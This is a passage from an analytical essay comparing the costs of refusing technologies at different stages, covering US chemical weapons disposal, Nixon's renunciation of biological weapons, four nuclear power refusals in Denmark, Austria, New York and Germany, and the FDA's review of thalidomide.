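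The army decided separately how many plants to build. It had considered moving the whole stock to one or two sites, but in 1988 it chose to build a plant at every depot because it thought moving the weapons was too dangerous. It therefore had to pay for nine plants and get permits from eight states. GAO reported in 1997 that sharing plants could save up to $2.6 billion in construction and operating costs, not counting the cost of transport. By then, public opposition to moving the weapons had grown.

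Federal waste law allows a state to set stricter rules than the national ones, and several did. Kentucky and Indiana required the army to show that burning the weapons would have no acute or chronic effect on health or the environment. The Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, said proving this would take a thirty-year study. Utah's approval of the plant at Tooele took 17 months longer than the army had expected. Defense officials complained that some states changed what they wanted from a health assessment when the work was well advanced.

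Many people living near the depots feared the incinerators' emissions. More than 44,000 people lived within ten kilometres of the depot at Aberdeen, Maryland. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the army had little credibility and had dealt inadequately with public concerns. The neighbours had reason to be careful, but waiting was also dangerous because the weapons were old and an earthquake or aircraft crash could release their contents. Greenberg (2003), in *Public Health, Law, and Local Control*, cites an estimate that continued storage at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, was far riskier than incineration.

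Congress responded with a law for 1993 that required the army to report on alternatives to incineration. Laws for 1997 funded trials of them and barred construction at two depots, Pueblo in Colorado and Blue Grass in Kentucky, until some months after the Secretary of Defense had reported on the options. Officials did not choose methods for these two sites until 2003. By 2001, sixteen years after the first law, the army had destroyed just over 23 per cent of the stock, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disposal of Chemical Arms in U.S. Lags as Costs Mount*.

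Both sites ended up using neutralisation, which breaks the agent down chemically instead of burning it. At Pueblo, microbes then digested what was left. At Blue Grass, the plan was to treat the remaining liquid by a new process, but the system turned out to be less safe than intended. The army instead sent the liquid to be incinerated at a licensed plant in another community, after Kentucky residents had kept an incinerator out of their own.

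These two depots held the last tenth of the stock. Michael Abaie, who ran the work there, said in the Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable on the Successful Destruction* that destroying it had cost a little over 13.5 billion dollars. Cleaning and closing the plants would cost another two to three billion dollars.

### Lateness or method?

We can roughly estimate the cost of the change of method from the figure for the last tenth. If the whole programme cost 40 billion dollars, the first nine tenths cost about 26.5 billion and the last tenth about 13.5 billion. At the earlier price per ton, the last tenth would have cost about 3 billion, so the excess is roughly 10.5 billion.

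However, comparing by weight overstates the excess cost at Pueblo and Blue Grass. Much of the agent elsewhere was in large containers, which are easier to empty than shells. Pueblo and Blue Grass held a tenth of the agent but more than a quarter of the items in the stock. At the other sites' cost per item, destroying the two depots' stock would have cost about 9.6 billion dollars, which reduces the excess to about 4 billion. On these figures, the change of method accounts for between a tenth and a quarter of the total cost.

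Neither figure is precise. Opposition to incineration also slowed the plants that did use it, which would make the share larger. But even a small depot needs a whole plant, so destroying Blue Grass's 523 tons would have cost money by any method. The estimate had also reached $24 billion by 2002, before officials chose methods for the last two sites, so much of the growth had other causes.

Neutralisation is not always slow. The army used it for bulk containers at other sites. Russia declared a larger stock than the United States, neutralised most of it and finished in 2017, with American help, though under rules that American officials considered less strict. The delay and expense at Pueblo and Blue Grass came from rejecting a method that already worked, then developing, building and testing another while the weapons aged.

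How much harm the delay did depends on which earlier refusal one has in mind. If Nixon had given up chemical weapons in 1969 along with the biological ones, the army would have had the same dismantling to do, because most of the munitions already existed. But it would have avoided decades of guarding them and some of the problems that came with age. At Pueblo and Blue Grass, for instance, the contents of some munitions had solidified and would no longer drain, so the army had to bring in special detonation chambers.

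Disposal in 1969 might well have been far cheaper, but largely because standards were lower. Until the end of the 1960s the army burned unwanted chemical munitions in open pits, buried them or dumped them in the ocean. It made its last ocean dump in August 1970. These methods left hazards for anyone who later fished the water or dug up the ground. Much of the money the army spent after 1985 went on avoiding those hazards, so some of the apparent cost of delay was the cost of safer disposal.

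Refusing before the army made the weapons would have saved nearly all of the money. Whether millions of filled munitions were already in storage mattered more than the year of the decision. Most of the $40 billion disposal cost came from building the stockpile rather than from giving it up, and the people who built it left their successors to pay. The 1985 law ordered the destruction of obsolete weapons when the government still meant to have chemical weapons, and the old munitions would have leaked and decayed under any policy.

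Those successors also badly underestimated the cost of giving up the stockpile. GAO warned in 1990, 1991, 1995 and 1997 that the army would need more time or money than it had planned for, and was right each time. If officials looking at the actual munitions could be so wrong, probably no one deciding in the 1950s whether to build them could have forecast that cost, though they could have known there would be one.

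### Why the biological weapons were easier to give up

Nixon's staff took up Laird's request, and on 28 May 1969 the administration ordered an interagency study of chemical and biological weapons. The study took about six months and found no compelling military advantage in biological weapons. Disease takes days to develop, so a biological weapon is of little use to a commander who needs to stop an attack quickly. Weather can ruin its effect, and an infection can spread to friendly troops or neutral countries. In his announcement, Nixon said that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences".

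The country had another way to deter a biological attack. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, recalled him saying that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would reply with nuclear weapons. Oppenheimer's committee had counted on atomic bombs in the same way when it opposed the hydrogen bomb. Biological weapons are also cheap compared with nuclear ones. A superpower therefore had an interest in keeping them disreputable, since it gained little from them and a poor country might gain a lot.

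The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some offensive biological capability, but Laird, their civilian superior, favoured giving it up, and few commanders had plans that depended on it. By contrast, the army had kept chemical weapons for decades to deter a chemical attack on its troops, and it faced a Soviet army with a large stock of its own. So the President could, after a single review, give up biological weapons and keep chemical ones without contradicting himself.

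It is unclear which of these reasons mattered most to Nixon. He was under attack over the Vietnam War, including the use of tear gas and herbicides there, and giving up weapons that his commanders hardly wanted was an easy way to win praise. Whatever his motives, the United States could give up these weapons without having to replace them, as South Africa could with its bombs.

Destroying the biological weapons was also much simpler than destroying chemical weapons. The stock was tiny compared with the roughly 30,500 tons of chemical agent that the CDC gives for 1986, and most of it was in bulk storage rather than in finished munitions. Most biological agents are living organisms, so heat or disinfectant kills them, leaving dead organic matter. A White House memorandum in the State Department's published records shows that the agencies had agreed on every phase of the army's plan except the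 last, which was what to do with the material once it was no longer active. The army could begin before that was settled.

In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, poisons made by living things, after members of Congress pointed out that he had not mentioned them. The army destroyed most of the stock at Pine Bluff between May 1971 and May 1972, and the rest elsewhere within another year. This needed no new kind of plant and cost very little compared with destroying chemical weapons. Part of Fort Detrick, the main biological laboratory, was later used for cancer research, and the plant at Pine Bluff became a centre for toxicology.

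### A convention without inspectors

The renunciation helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The convention forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that peaceful purposes do not justify. Members had nine months to destroy what they held or turn it to peaceful use. The convention set up no body to carry out inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

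American officials could accept this because they had already given up the weapons and would lose nothing more by signing. Giving them up had been easy because officials thought the weapons had little military value. For the same reason, they believed a rival would gain little by cheating, so checking seemed less important.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising to have no such weapons, and then expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it created a network of laboratories and factories, later known as Biopreparat, that officially did civilian work on medicines and vaccines. Together with military laboratories, the network employed tens of thousands of people.

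In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city but could not prove it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's staff to give up biological weapons, at first thought the meat explanation plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been in the first days of April. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Establishing the cause took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet Union, even though dozens of people had died in a large city.

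*A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) says that Nixon's decision had unintended consequences, and Soviet suspicion may have been one of them. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who left for the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were lying and had secretly continued their programme. Sakharov had expected Stalin's circle to react the same way to American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. The Biopreparat officials may have sincerely believed this, or it may have been a convenient excuse for people whose careers depended on the Soviet programme. Either way, the convention gave the Soviets no means of confirming that the Americans had stopped.

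The Soviet violation does not show that the United States was wrong to give up biological weapons, because US security rested on nuclear weapons and the argument for giving up biological ones had never assumed that Moscow would do the same. The violation harmed residents of Sverdlovsk most directly. But it also shows that a signature is weak evidence that a state has given something up. A country that had relied on the treaty for its safety would have been in danger without knowing it.

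The destruction of chemical weapons is far easier to verify than that of biological weapons. An army needs thousands of tons of chemical weapons to fight with them, and inspectors can count shells and watch a plant destroy them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare their stocks and admit inspectors, and a separate body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, monitors the destruction. A state with biological weapons needs no large stock, because it can keep small samples and grow more. Much of the equipment is also dual-use, meaning that the same vessels can produce vaccines or weapons. Biological stocks were therefore easy to destroy because they were small, but hidden ones were hard to find for the same reason. AI models present a similar difficulty, because their owners can delete one copy and keep another.

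Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons they know about. When American officials announced the end of their own chemical stockpile in 2023, they said that Russia and Syria had destroyed their declared stocks but still had undeclared ones, and that both had used chemical weapons. Efforts to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's biological sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never allowed visits to its military biological laboratories.

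## Nuclear power: four refusals at four stages

Denmark turned down nuclear power when it had only plans, Austria when it had a finished station, and New York State after a finished station had run at low power. Germany closed reactors that had been supplying about a quarter of its electricity. The technology was much the same each time, so the four decisions are a natural way to compare refusals at different stages. The comparison is rough because the four places also differed in size, wealth, law and the other fuels available to them.

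### Refusal on paper

In 1985, the Danish parliament told planners to leave nuclear power out of the country's energy plans. The electricity companies had no reactor on order and no plant to dismantle, so they lost little beyond what they had spent on studies.

That assessment leaves out the benefits Denmark gave up. It burned coal instead, which still provided about nine tenths of its electricity in 1990. Danes also still faced the risk of a reactor accident, because Sweden had two reactors at Barsebäck, about 20 kilometres across the water from Copenhagen, and did not close the second until 2005.

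### Two finished stations

Zwentendorf had one reactor of about 700 megawatts, and Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, had one of about 820 megawatts. Neither plant ever sold electricity.

Austria's conservative People's Party decided in 1968 to build the Zwentendorf nuclear plant, and a Social Democratic government began building it, according to the House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*. The People's Party withdrew its support in 1977. Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, then tied his own future to a yes vote in the referendum. The no side won with 50.5 per cent, a margin of about 30,000 votes, so voters who only wanted Kreisky gone may have decided the result. Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978.

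The environmental scientist Donella Meadows (1987) listed what Austrians had learned since construction began. Mechanical problems had permanently shut two of the four German stations of the same design. Zwentendorf stood on an earthquake fault, and floodwater from the Danube had seeped into the containment vessel. Alpine villages, Hungary, Egypt and China had all refused to take the waste. Meadows opposed nuclear power, and her list is the opponents' case. Still, only the first item required waiting for other reactors to run. Planners could have surveyed the fault and asked the villages before construction.

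Meadows puts the cost of building the station at 8 billion schillings, while Jungle World puts it at 5.2 billion. The station's website, NPP Zwentendorf, gives an eventual total of 14 billion schillings (€1.02 billion), including maintenance and liquidation. Between 6 and 9 billion schillings was therefore spent after the station was complete. The owners sold the unused fuel rods, and the trained staff found work elsewhere in the energy industry or at German reactors. Austria had no blackouts, but the electricity companies built a coal-fired station a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr.

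Shoreham's costs rose even more. In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed a reactor costing $65 million to $75 million, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). By 1969 it had chosen a bigger reactor and expected to pay $217 million. The estimate was $560 million when construction began in 1973, and the final cost was $5.6 billion. LILCO blamed most of the increase on federal safety rules that kept changing during construction. Delay also increased borrowing, and interest alone came to $2 billion.

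Evacuation planning kept the station from opening. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, required a workable emergency plan for the surrounding area before a new station could run at full power. Long Island is narrow, and the roads off it lead west through New York City, so people east of Shoreham would have had to drive towards the reactor to escape. In 1983 Suffolk County withdrew from planning altogether. Its legislature resolved that no local plan would protect residents in a serious accident, according to a filing in NRC records.

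The new rule was in effect a gate, but the NRC introduced it when the station was nearly complete, and it gave the county something close to a veto. Long Island had the same shape in 1965, so anyone could have asked then how people would get away. If they couldn't, stopping the project at that point would have cost LILCO almost nothing. Three Mile Island made officials take seriously a question they had been able to ignore, though it revealed no new facts about the island's roads.

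LILCO went ahead without the county. In August 1985 it ran the reactor at up to 5 per cent of capacity, because its managers thought a full licence was likely and further delay would only add to the cost. The test made the reactor and its fuel radioactive but produced no commercial electricity. Austria had been able to sell its fuel, whereas disposing of Shoreham's fuel cost $115 million.

Long Islanders had other reasons to turn against the project, including anger over their bills and LILCO's slow repairs after a hurricane in September 1985, and the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. That summer the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, or LIPA, to close the station. In October 1987 the NRC dropped its requirement that state and local governments take part in evacuation planning, and the state then tried harder to close Shoreham, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y.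 A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Governor Mario Cuomo negotiated a settlement in which LILCO promised never to operate the reactor and handed it to LIPA for one dollar. The NRC granted a full-power licence in April 1989, some weeks after LILCO agreed to give up the station.

Leaving Shoreham idle was expensive too. LIPA (1990) told the NRC that LILCO was spending about $150 million a year to own and maintain the plant while it waited for permission to dismantle it. The dismantling cost $181.5 million and finished on time. LILCO's total cost for closing the station and owning the property was $965 million, including $418 million in local taxes and payments in place of taxes.

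### Who paid for Shoreham

Meadows had doubted that Americans could walk away from a finished station as the Austrians had, partly because the loss would fall on private investors. LILCO's investors did resist, but they paid less than half of the cost. State regulators blamed bad management for $1.4 billion of it and charged that to the shareholders, who could deduct part of it from tax. The shareholders also went without dividends for five years. Customers, who had not chosen to build the reactor and got no power from it, were left to pay the other $4.2 billion over forty years, plus the cost of closing the station. The New York State Comptroller found that Shoreham accounted for 32 per cent of the average household's electricity bill in 1994, or $424.

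LIPA later took over LILCO's electricity business and its Shoreham debt. According to the Long Island Press (2011), this still caused resentment more than twenty years after the settlement. Suffolk residents were paying an extra 2.5 per cent on their electricity bills to make up for excessive property taxes that LILCO had paid on the station.

Spreading the loss over forty years kept LILCO out of bankruptcy and probably made the refusal politically possible. But it also weakened the lesson for other companies that might keep building despite local opposition, because most of the people paying had never had a say in the decision.

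### Closing working reactors in Germany

Germany first decided to give up nuclear power through an agreement with the electricity companies. A government of Social Democrats and Greens, formed in 1998, negotiated the phase-out over the next two years. A 2002 law put it into effect by giving each reactor a quota of electricity it could still produce. Companies could transfer quotas between reactors, and the last reactor would probably close in about 2022. The refusal came late but cost little, because the companies could keep earning money from reactors they had already built.

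In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government increased the quotas, which pushed the last closure into the 2030s. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and Merkel's government suspended the extension within days. By August a new law had cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors for good and set closing dates for the other nine, the last at the end of 2022.

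The end date was therefore about the same as in the original plan, but fixed dates had replaced flexible quotas, and some companies no longer had enough time to use their full quotas. The companies put their losses at about €19 billion and argued that the law amounted to expropriation, according to DW's *German utilities win nuclear dispute*.

The Federal Constitutional Court rejected most of that argument in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016). It held that the law was mostly constitutional and that the quotas were not property rights in themselves. The state had restricted how the companies could use their reactors but had not taken the reactors. It could also withdraw the extra quotas granted in 2010 without compensation.

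But the court found two violations of the right to property. The first was that RWE and Vattenfall, two of the four companies, could not use up their 2002 quotas in their own groups' reactors before the closing dates. The second concerned money that companies had invested because of the extension, between parliament's approval of it in late 2010 and 16 March 2011. The government had in effect invited this investment, and the companies had made it in good faith, as Clean Energy Wire's *German utilities eligible for “adequate” nuclear exit compensation* (2016) put it. The state therefore owed them some compensation when it reversed the extension.

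Parliament took two attempts to repair the law. The first, an amendment passed in 2018, offered up to €1 billion in compensation, but the companies would not have learned the exact amount until 2023. Vattenfall also complained that it could sell its leftover quotas to only one buyer, which could more or less dictate the terms. In 2020 the court ruled that the amendment had never taken effect, because it depended on an approval that the European Commission had not given, and that parliament still had to fix the problem (World Nuclear News' *Vattenfall proves German compensation plan is flawed*). Vattenfall was meanwhile pursuing a claim for several billion euros before an arbitration tribunal in Washington.

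In March 2021 the government settled with all four companies for €2.428 billion, and they dropped their lawsuits. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. A senior environment official said the price was well below what Vattenfall had sought in Washington. Friends of the Earth Germany thought it was much too high.

About €2.3 billion of the settlement was for unused quotas, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law, settles disputes with plant operators*. At the agreed rate of €33.22 per megawatt-hour, that covers about 69 million megawatt-hours, roughly what Germany's seventeen reactors used to produce in six months. Only the remaining €130 million or so was for investments that the extension had encouraged.

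The extension therefore gave the companies a stronger legal claim but added only about a twentieth to the bill. Most of the compensation was for promises the state had made in 2002, when it was trying to phase out nuclear power gently. The extension added so little because it lasted less than five months. If the Fukushima accident had happened five years later, the companies would have had far more investment to claim for.

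Germany's last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023. The government had kept them running for three and a half months past the deadline because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies.

### Comparing the losses

| Refusal | Stage | Money lost | Exit cost | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1985 | Idea: plans, no order | Studies | Almost none | The electricity companies |
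| Austria, 1978 | End of build-out: finished, never started | 5.2 to 8 billion schillings | 6 to 9 billion schillings, including idle years | Mostly publicly owned electricity companies, and through them customers and taxpayers |
| Shoreham, 1989 | End of build-out: finished and tested at low power | $5.6 billion | $965 million | Shareholders $1.4 billion, customers the rest |
| Germany, 2011 | Use: a quarter of the country's electricity | Remaining life of the reactors, which the companies put at €19 billion | €2.43 billion in compensation, plus replacement power | Taxpayers and electricity customers |

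Refusing a nuclear station loses the most money when the station has just been finished, because it costs a great deal to build and fairly little to run. Each year of operation then earns back some of the investment, so a later refusal loses less. Most of the eight reactors that Germany closed in 2011 had run for around thirty years, whereas Austria and Long Island refused after paying for their plants and before earning anything back.

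Zwentendorf and Shoreham were refused at almost the same stage, but Shoreham lost several times as much money. Much of the difference came from years of borrowing and redesign while LILCO, the county and the regulators fought over whether the plant would open. Refusing a finished station quickly can therefore cost far less than refusing it after a long dispute.

The losses from Germany's refusal look fairly small in the table, considering how much electricity the country gave up. Germany used nuclear power heavily but had not reached the stage of dependence, since it closed eight reactors at once without blackouts. Other power stations could make up the difference, but many of them burned coal.

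### Did the German refusal do more harm than the reactors?

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, concluded that it did. They put the social cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Even the lower annual figure exceeds the entire settlement the companies received.

Estimating this cost requires working out what would have happened if the reactors had stayed open. Comparing the years before and after 2011 isn't enough, because too much else changed. Germany's renewable capacity more than doubled between 2010 and 2017, and coal became cheaper. Total output from coal barely changed over those years, but the argument is that it would have fallen if the reactors had kept running.

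Jarvis and his co-authors used hourly records from 2010 to 2019 to train a machine-learning model of the electricity market. They trained it to predict each power station's output from demand, fuel prices, wind and solar supply, and grid limits. They then used it to predict every station's hourly output with and without the closures. The difference is the estimated effect of the closures, and from it they calculated the extra fuel costs, carbon emissions and local pollution. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that coal and imported electricity made up most of the shortfall, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables.

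The figure of 1,100 deaths a year often cited in discussions of this research comes from an earlier working paper of the same title by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), which put the total cost at $12 billion a year. The Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) divides that total into $8.7 billion for the deaths, at $7.9 million each, $1.8 billion for carbon dioxide and $1.6 billion for more expensive electricity. The published article replaced the $12 billion with its lower range, so the older death count should not be paired with the newer cost. The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet (2026) estimates 24,000 deaths over the whole phase-out, or roughly 1,600 to 2,000 a year. It assumes that coal replaced 98 per cent of the lost electricity until 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the finding by Deschenes and his colleagues that imports played a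 large part in replacing it.

The benefits of closing the reactors look small by comparison. The Toulouse commentary uses an estimate of about $3 per megawatt-hour for the accidents and waste avoided, which comes to less than $200 million a year. Those benefits would have to be at least fifteen times larger to match even the lowest published estimate of the costs. A country might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to rule out an accident that could empty a region for decades, but it would have to be willing to pay far more to justify the closures.

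Some researchers have found a milder effect on the climate. Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (*Nuclear phase-out*, 2025) compared Germany's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels with those of a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of countries that had kept their reactors. They chose the weights to match Germany's record before 2011, giving just over half to Czechia and nearly a third to the Netherlands. Germany's actual emissions were then higher than the synthetic version's until 2017. The gap narrowed as renewables grew, and by 2023 it was too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

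This answers only part of the objection. Loiacono and her colleagues measured carbon dioxide, not deaths, and cleaner air in 2023 could not reverse the deaths that coal smoke caused in 2013. The result also depends on the method. Renuart and Li, whom they cite, used a similar comparison but counted all carbon dioxide emissions up to 2019, and found a lasting increase.

The main disagreement is over whether the phase-out caused Germany to build wind and solar power that it would not otherwise have built. If so, the phase-out deserves credit for the coal that this power later displaced. If not, Germany could have kept the reactors and closed coal stations instead, and matching its neighbours by 2023 does not justify the phase-out. It seems more likely that Germany would have built at least a large share of the wind and solar power anyway, because it had been subsidising renewables heavily since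 2000 and continued to do so when it extended the reactors' lives in 2010.

Mark Delucchi, a researcher who commented on the working paper in Grist, thought it more important to ask how much nuclear power the world should have in the long term as it gives up fossil fuels. That is a fair point about energy policy, but it doesn't bear on whether Germany should have closed working reactors before coal stations. Jarvis replied that public debate had focused on prices and carbon and had barely considered air pollution.

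On this evidence, Germany's closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented, which would make them a false refusal. But the harm came from closing nuclear plants before coal plants, and refusing earlier would not have prevented it. If Germany had turned down nuclear power in the 1960s, it would almost certainly have burned more coal for decades, with dirtier equipment. The same reasoning counts against Denmark's refusal, which was the cheapest of the four to carry out but left the country relying on coal, and its people breathing the smoke, for years afterwards.

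### Reopening the decisions

Only the Danish refusal appears to be under formal review in 2026. In one respect it is the easiest to revisit, because it is a parliamentary decision that parliament can reverse. But Denmark would still have to create a nuclear industry and its regulator almost from nothing.

Austria has instead written its ban into its constitution. Public opinion on opening the Zwentendorf plant had been evenly divided until the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when support fell to 10 per cent. The plant's owners had given up on it the year before.

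The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Cuomo wanted the Shoreham reactor destroyed so that nobody could revive it. New York never gave up nuclear power elsewhere in the state, and in 2025 its governor ordered the state power authority to develop a new reactor, though not on Long Island. Germany has kept its reactors closed, though its politicians still argue about the decision. The companies are dismantling the reactors, and each year of that work makes a restart more expensive.

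## Thalidomide: the same drug stopped before sale and after it

Thalidomide, a sedative of the late 1950s, harmed babies in the womb. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with missing or shortened limbs, damaged hearts or other defects, and many died in infancy. West Germany and Britain stopped selling the drug in 1961, after several years of use, but the United States had never allowed it onto the market. Thalidomide gives a closer comparison between stopping early and stopping late than the four nuclear decisions do, because the drug was the same in all three countries, while the nuclear decisions involved different power stations and electricity grids.

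### On sale without a review

Grünenthal, a West German company, launched thalidomide in October 1957. It did not need permission, because West German law did not require companies to prove that a medicine was safe before selling it. British law did not require this either, and the Distillers Company began selling the drug in Britain in 1958.

Thalidomide seemed so harmless that West Germans could buy it without a prescription, according to the historian Warsh (2018), and many women took it for severe morning sickness. Its main selling point was that an overdose was very unlikely to kill, unlike an overdose of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. Grünenthal had not tested it on pregnant women.

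The first sign of trouble was nerve damage. From 1959, German doctors told Grünenthal about patients who had taken the drug for months and developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the hands and feet that sometimes did not go away. Much of West Germany made the drug prescription-only in 1961, mainly for this reason, but Grünenthal kept selling it.

### The American review clock

In 1938 the U.S. Congress barred companies from selling a new drug across state lines until they had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with reports of safety tests. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the FDA refused it or postponed it, to the 180th day at the latest.

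The law let officials refuse an application if tests showed that the drug was unsafe or if they had too little information to tell, so the company had to prove that the drug was safe. Once a drug was on sale, the burden shifted to the government, which had to hold a hearing and find that the drug was unsafe before it could suspend sales. The law did not require anyone to show that a drug worked.

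### Kelsey's review

On 12 September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. Supervisors there expected no problems with a sleeping pill, so they gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency six weeks earlier. She described the review in an oral history published by the FDA.

Kelsey reviewed the studies on people, while a chemist, Lee Geismar, and another pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, reviewed the rest. Geismar, who read German, caught mistakes in Merrell's translations. Oyama noticed that animals absorbed the drug poorly, so their survival after large doses was weak evidence that people could tolerate it. Kelsey found that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. Her husband, also a pharmacologist, called one section "an interesting collection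 of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

The FDA told Merrell within the sixty days that its application was incomplete and listed the gaps. Merrell sent more material, which started a new sixty-day period, and the reviewers found gaps in that too. By repeating this, they held the drug back for much longer than 180 days without formally refusing it. But they had to reply in time on every round, so staff reminded them on the fifty-ninth day. Kelsey understood that an application had once gone through because somebody forgot to reply.

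Early in 1961 Kelsey came across a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis after taking thalidomide for a long time. She thought this an odd side effect for a simple sleeping pill and asked Merrell for more proof of safety. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had already seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several phone calls with her. He went to Europe and reported that the condition was not particularly serious and that a poor diet might explain it, but Kelsey wasn't convinced. At the FDA's request, Merrell asked American doctors who had given the drug for long periods whether they had seen the same symptoms, and found several cases.

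The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. If a few months' use could injure an adult, a fetus exposed for up to nine months might also be at risk. Doctors had recently learned that some drugs harmed babies in ways they did not harm adults. Small babies could not break down the antibiotic chloramphenicol, and hormones given to prevent miscarriages had partly masculinised some girls. Merrell had studied thalidomide only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do a longer study, though it agreed to put a warning on the label. Kelsey was not thinking of missing limbs, and she said later that the neuritis had worried the FDA more.

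Merrell wanted the drug on sale by Christmas, the best season for sedatives, and pressed Kelsey hard. Its staff wrote and telephoned as often as three times a week, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch*, and Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* adds that they complained to her superiors. In May 1961 Kelsey wrote that Merrell apparently knew about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly. Murray called the letter slightly libellous. In September Merrell brought its own investigators to a conference, where some of them criticised the FDA until somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, a question nobody had the data to answer.

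On 30 November 1961 Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was withdrawing the drug because of a possible link with birth defects. Kelsey, who had not foreseen this danger, was very surprised. She had kept thalidomide off the market because the law let her insist on evidence of safety, which Merrell did not have.

German doctors had reported the same nerve damage earlier and in far more patients, yet Grünenthal kept selling the drug. Thalidomide was already on sale in West Germany, so someone had to show that it was dangerous enough to withdraw. A much smaller doubt was enough to delay it in the United States, where Merrell had to show that it was safe enough before selling it.

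Even so, the United States might have approved thalidomide if Merrell had submitted better studies, since the company was willing to print warnings about both neuritis and pregnancy. A warning would have been little help to many women, because thalidomide does its damage in the first weeks of pregnancy, often before a woman knows she is pregnant. The evidence that ended the application came from countries where people were already taking the drug. If every country had waited as the United States did, somebody would still have had to discover the danger some other way. Animal tests could have revealed it, but rats and mice are largely resistant, and researchers did not reproduce the defects in rabbits until 1962.

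### Why some American babies were affected

The 1938 law exempted drugs intended only for investigation by qualified experts. Under this exemption Merrell gave thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, although it had named only thirty or forty to Kelsey. It told many of the others that the drug would soon be on the market and that they need not bother much with records. Many patients never learned that they were taking an unapproved drug.

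The FDA found about seventeen affected babies in the United States. It linked ten to Merrell's samples and the others to tablets their mothers had obtained abroad. Kelsey did not claim the count was complete, since doctors had handed out samples casually and nobody knew how many pregnancies had ended early. Some later writers have argued that the true number was much higher.

Recovering the samples took months. In December 1961 Merrell warned only some doctors, and it did not write to the rest until early 1962. In April Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist who had just returned from Germany, showed Kelsey and a colleague photographs of the affected children. The FDA then demanded a list of everyone who had received the drug. Merrell reported that its recall was complete on 20 July, almost eight months after Grünenthal's withdrawal.

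A rough calculation suggests how much harm the review prevented. About 5,000 of the affected babies were West German, or 1,250 for each of the four years the drug was sold there. The United States had more than four times as many births as West Germany. If the FDA had let Merrell's application take effect in November 1960, a year of sales at the West German rate would have harmed more than 5,000 American babies. The real number would probably have been lower, because sales take time to build up and West Germans could buy the drug so easily, but it would almost certainly have been far above the actual seventeen.

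### Withdrawal, trial and compensation

By 1961 West German doctors were seeing many more cases of phocomelia, a rare defect in which a baby's hands or feet grow almost directly from the trunk. One of them, H. Weicker, wrote to American hospitals to ask whether they had noticed an increase. Only a centre in Cincinnati, Merrell's home city, had seen cases. Weicker mistakenly thought thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he took the lack of cases elsewhere as evidence that the drug was not the cause. Kelsey said that a letter from Grünenthal gave the same false impression.

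In mid-November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had been asking mothers what they had taken, told Grünenthal that he suspected thalidomide. The company resisted until a Sunday newspaper reported his suspicion on 26 November, and then withdrew the drug. Distillers followed within days. Canadian companies, which had started selling thalidomide in 1961, kept selling it until March 1962.

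Withdrawing thalidomide was quick and cheap compared with closing a reactor or destroying a chemical weapon, because patients could switch to other sedatives and the factories could make something else. Nearly all the harm from acting late had occurred before the withdrawal. Grünenthal could have prevented much of it by withdrawing the drug in 1960 over the nerve damage, even if nobody had yet suspected the danger in pregnancy.

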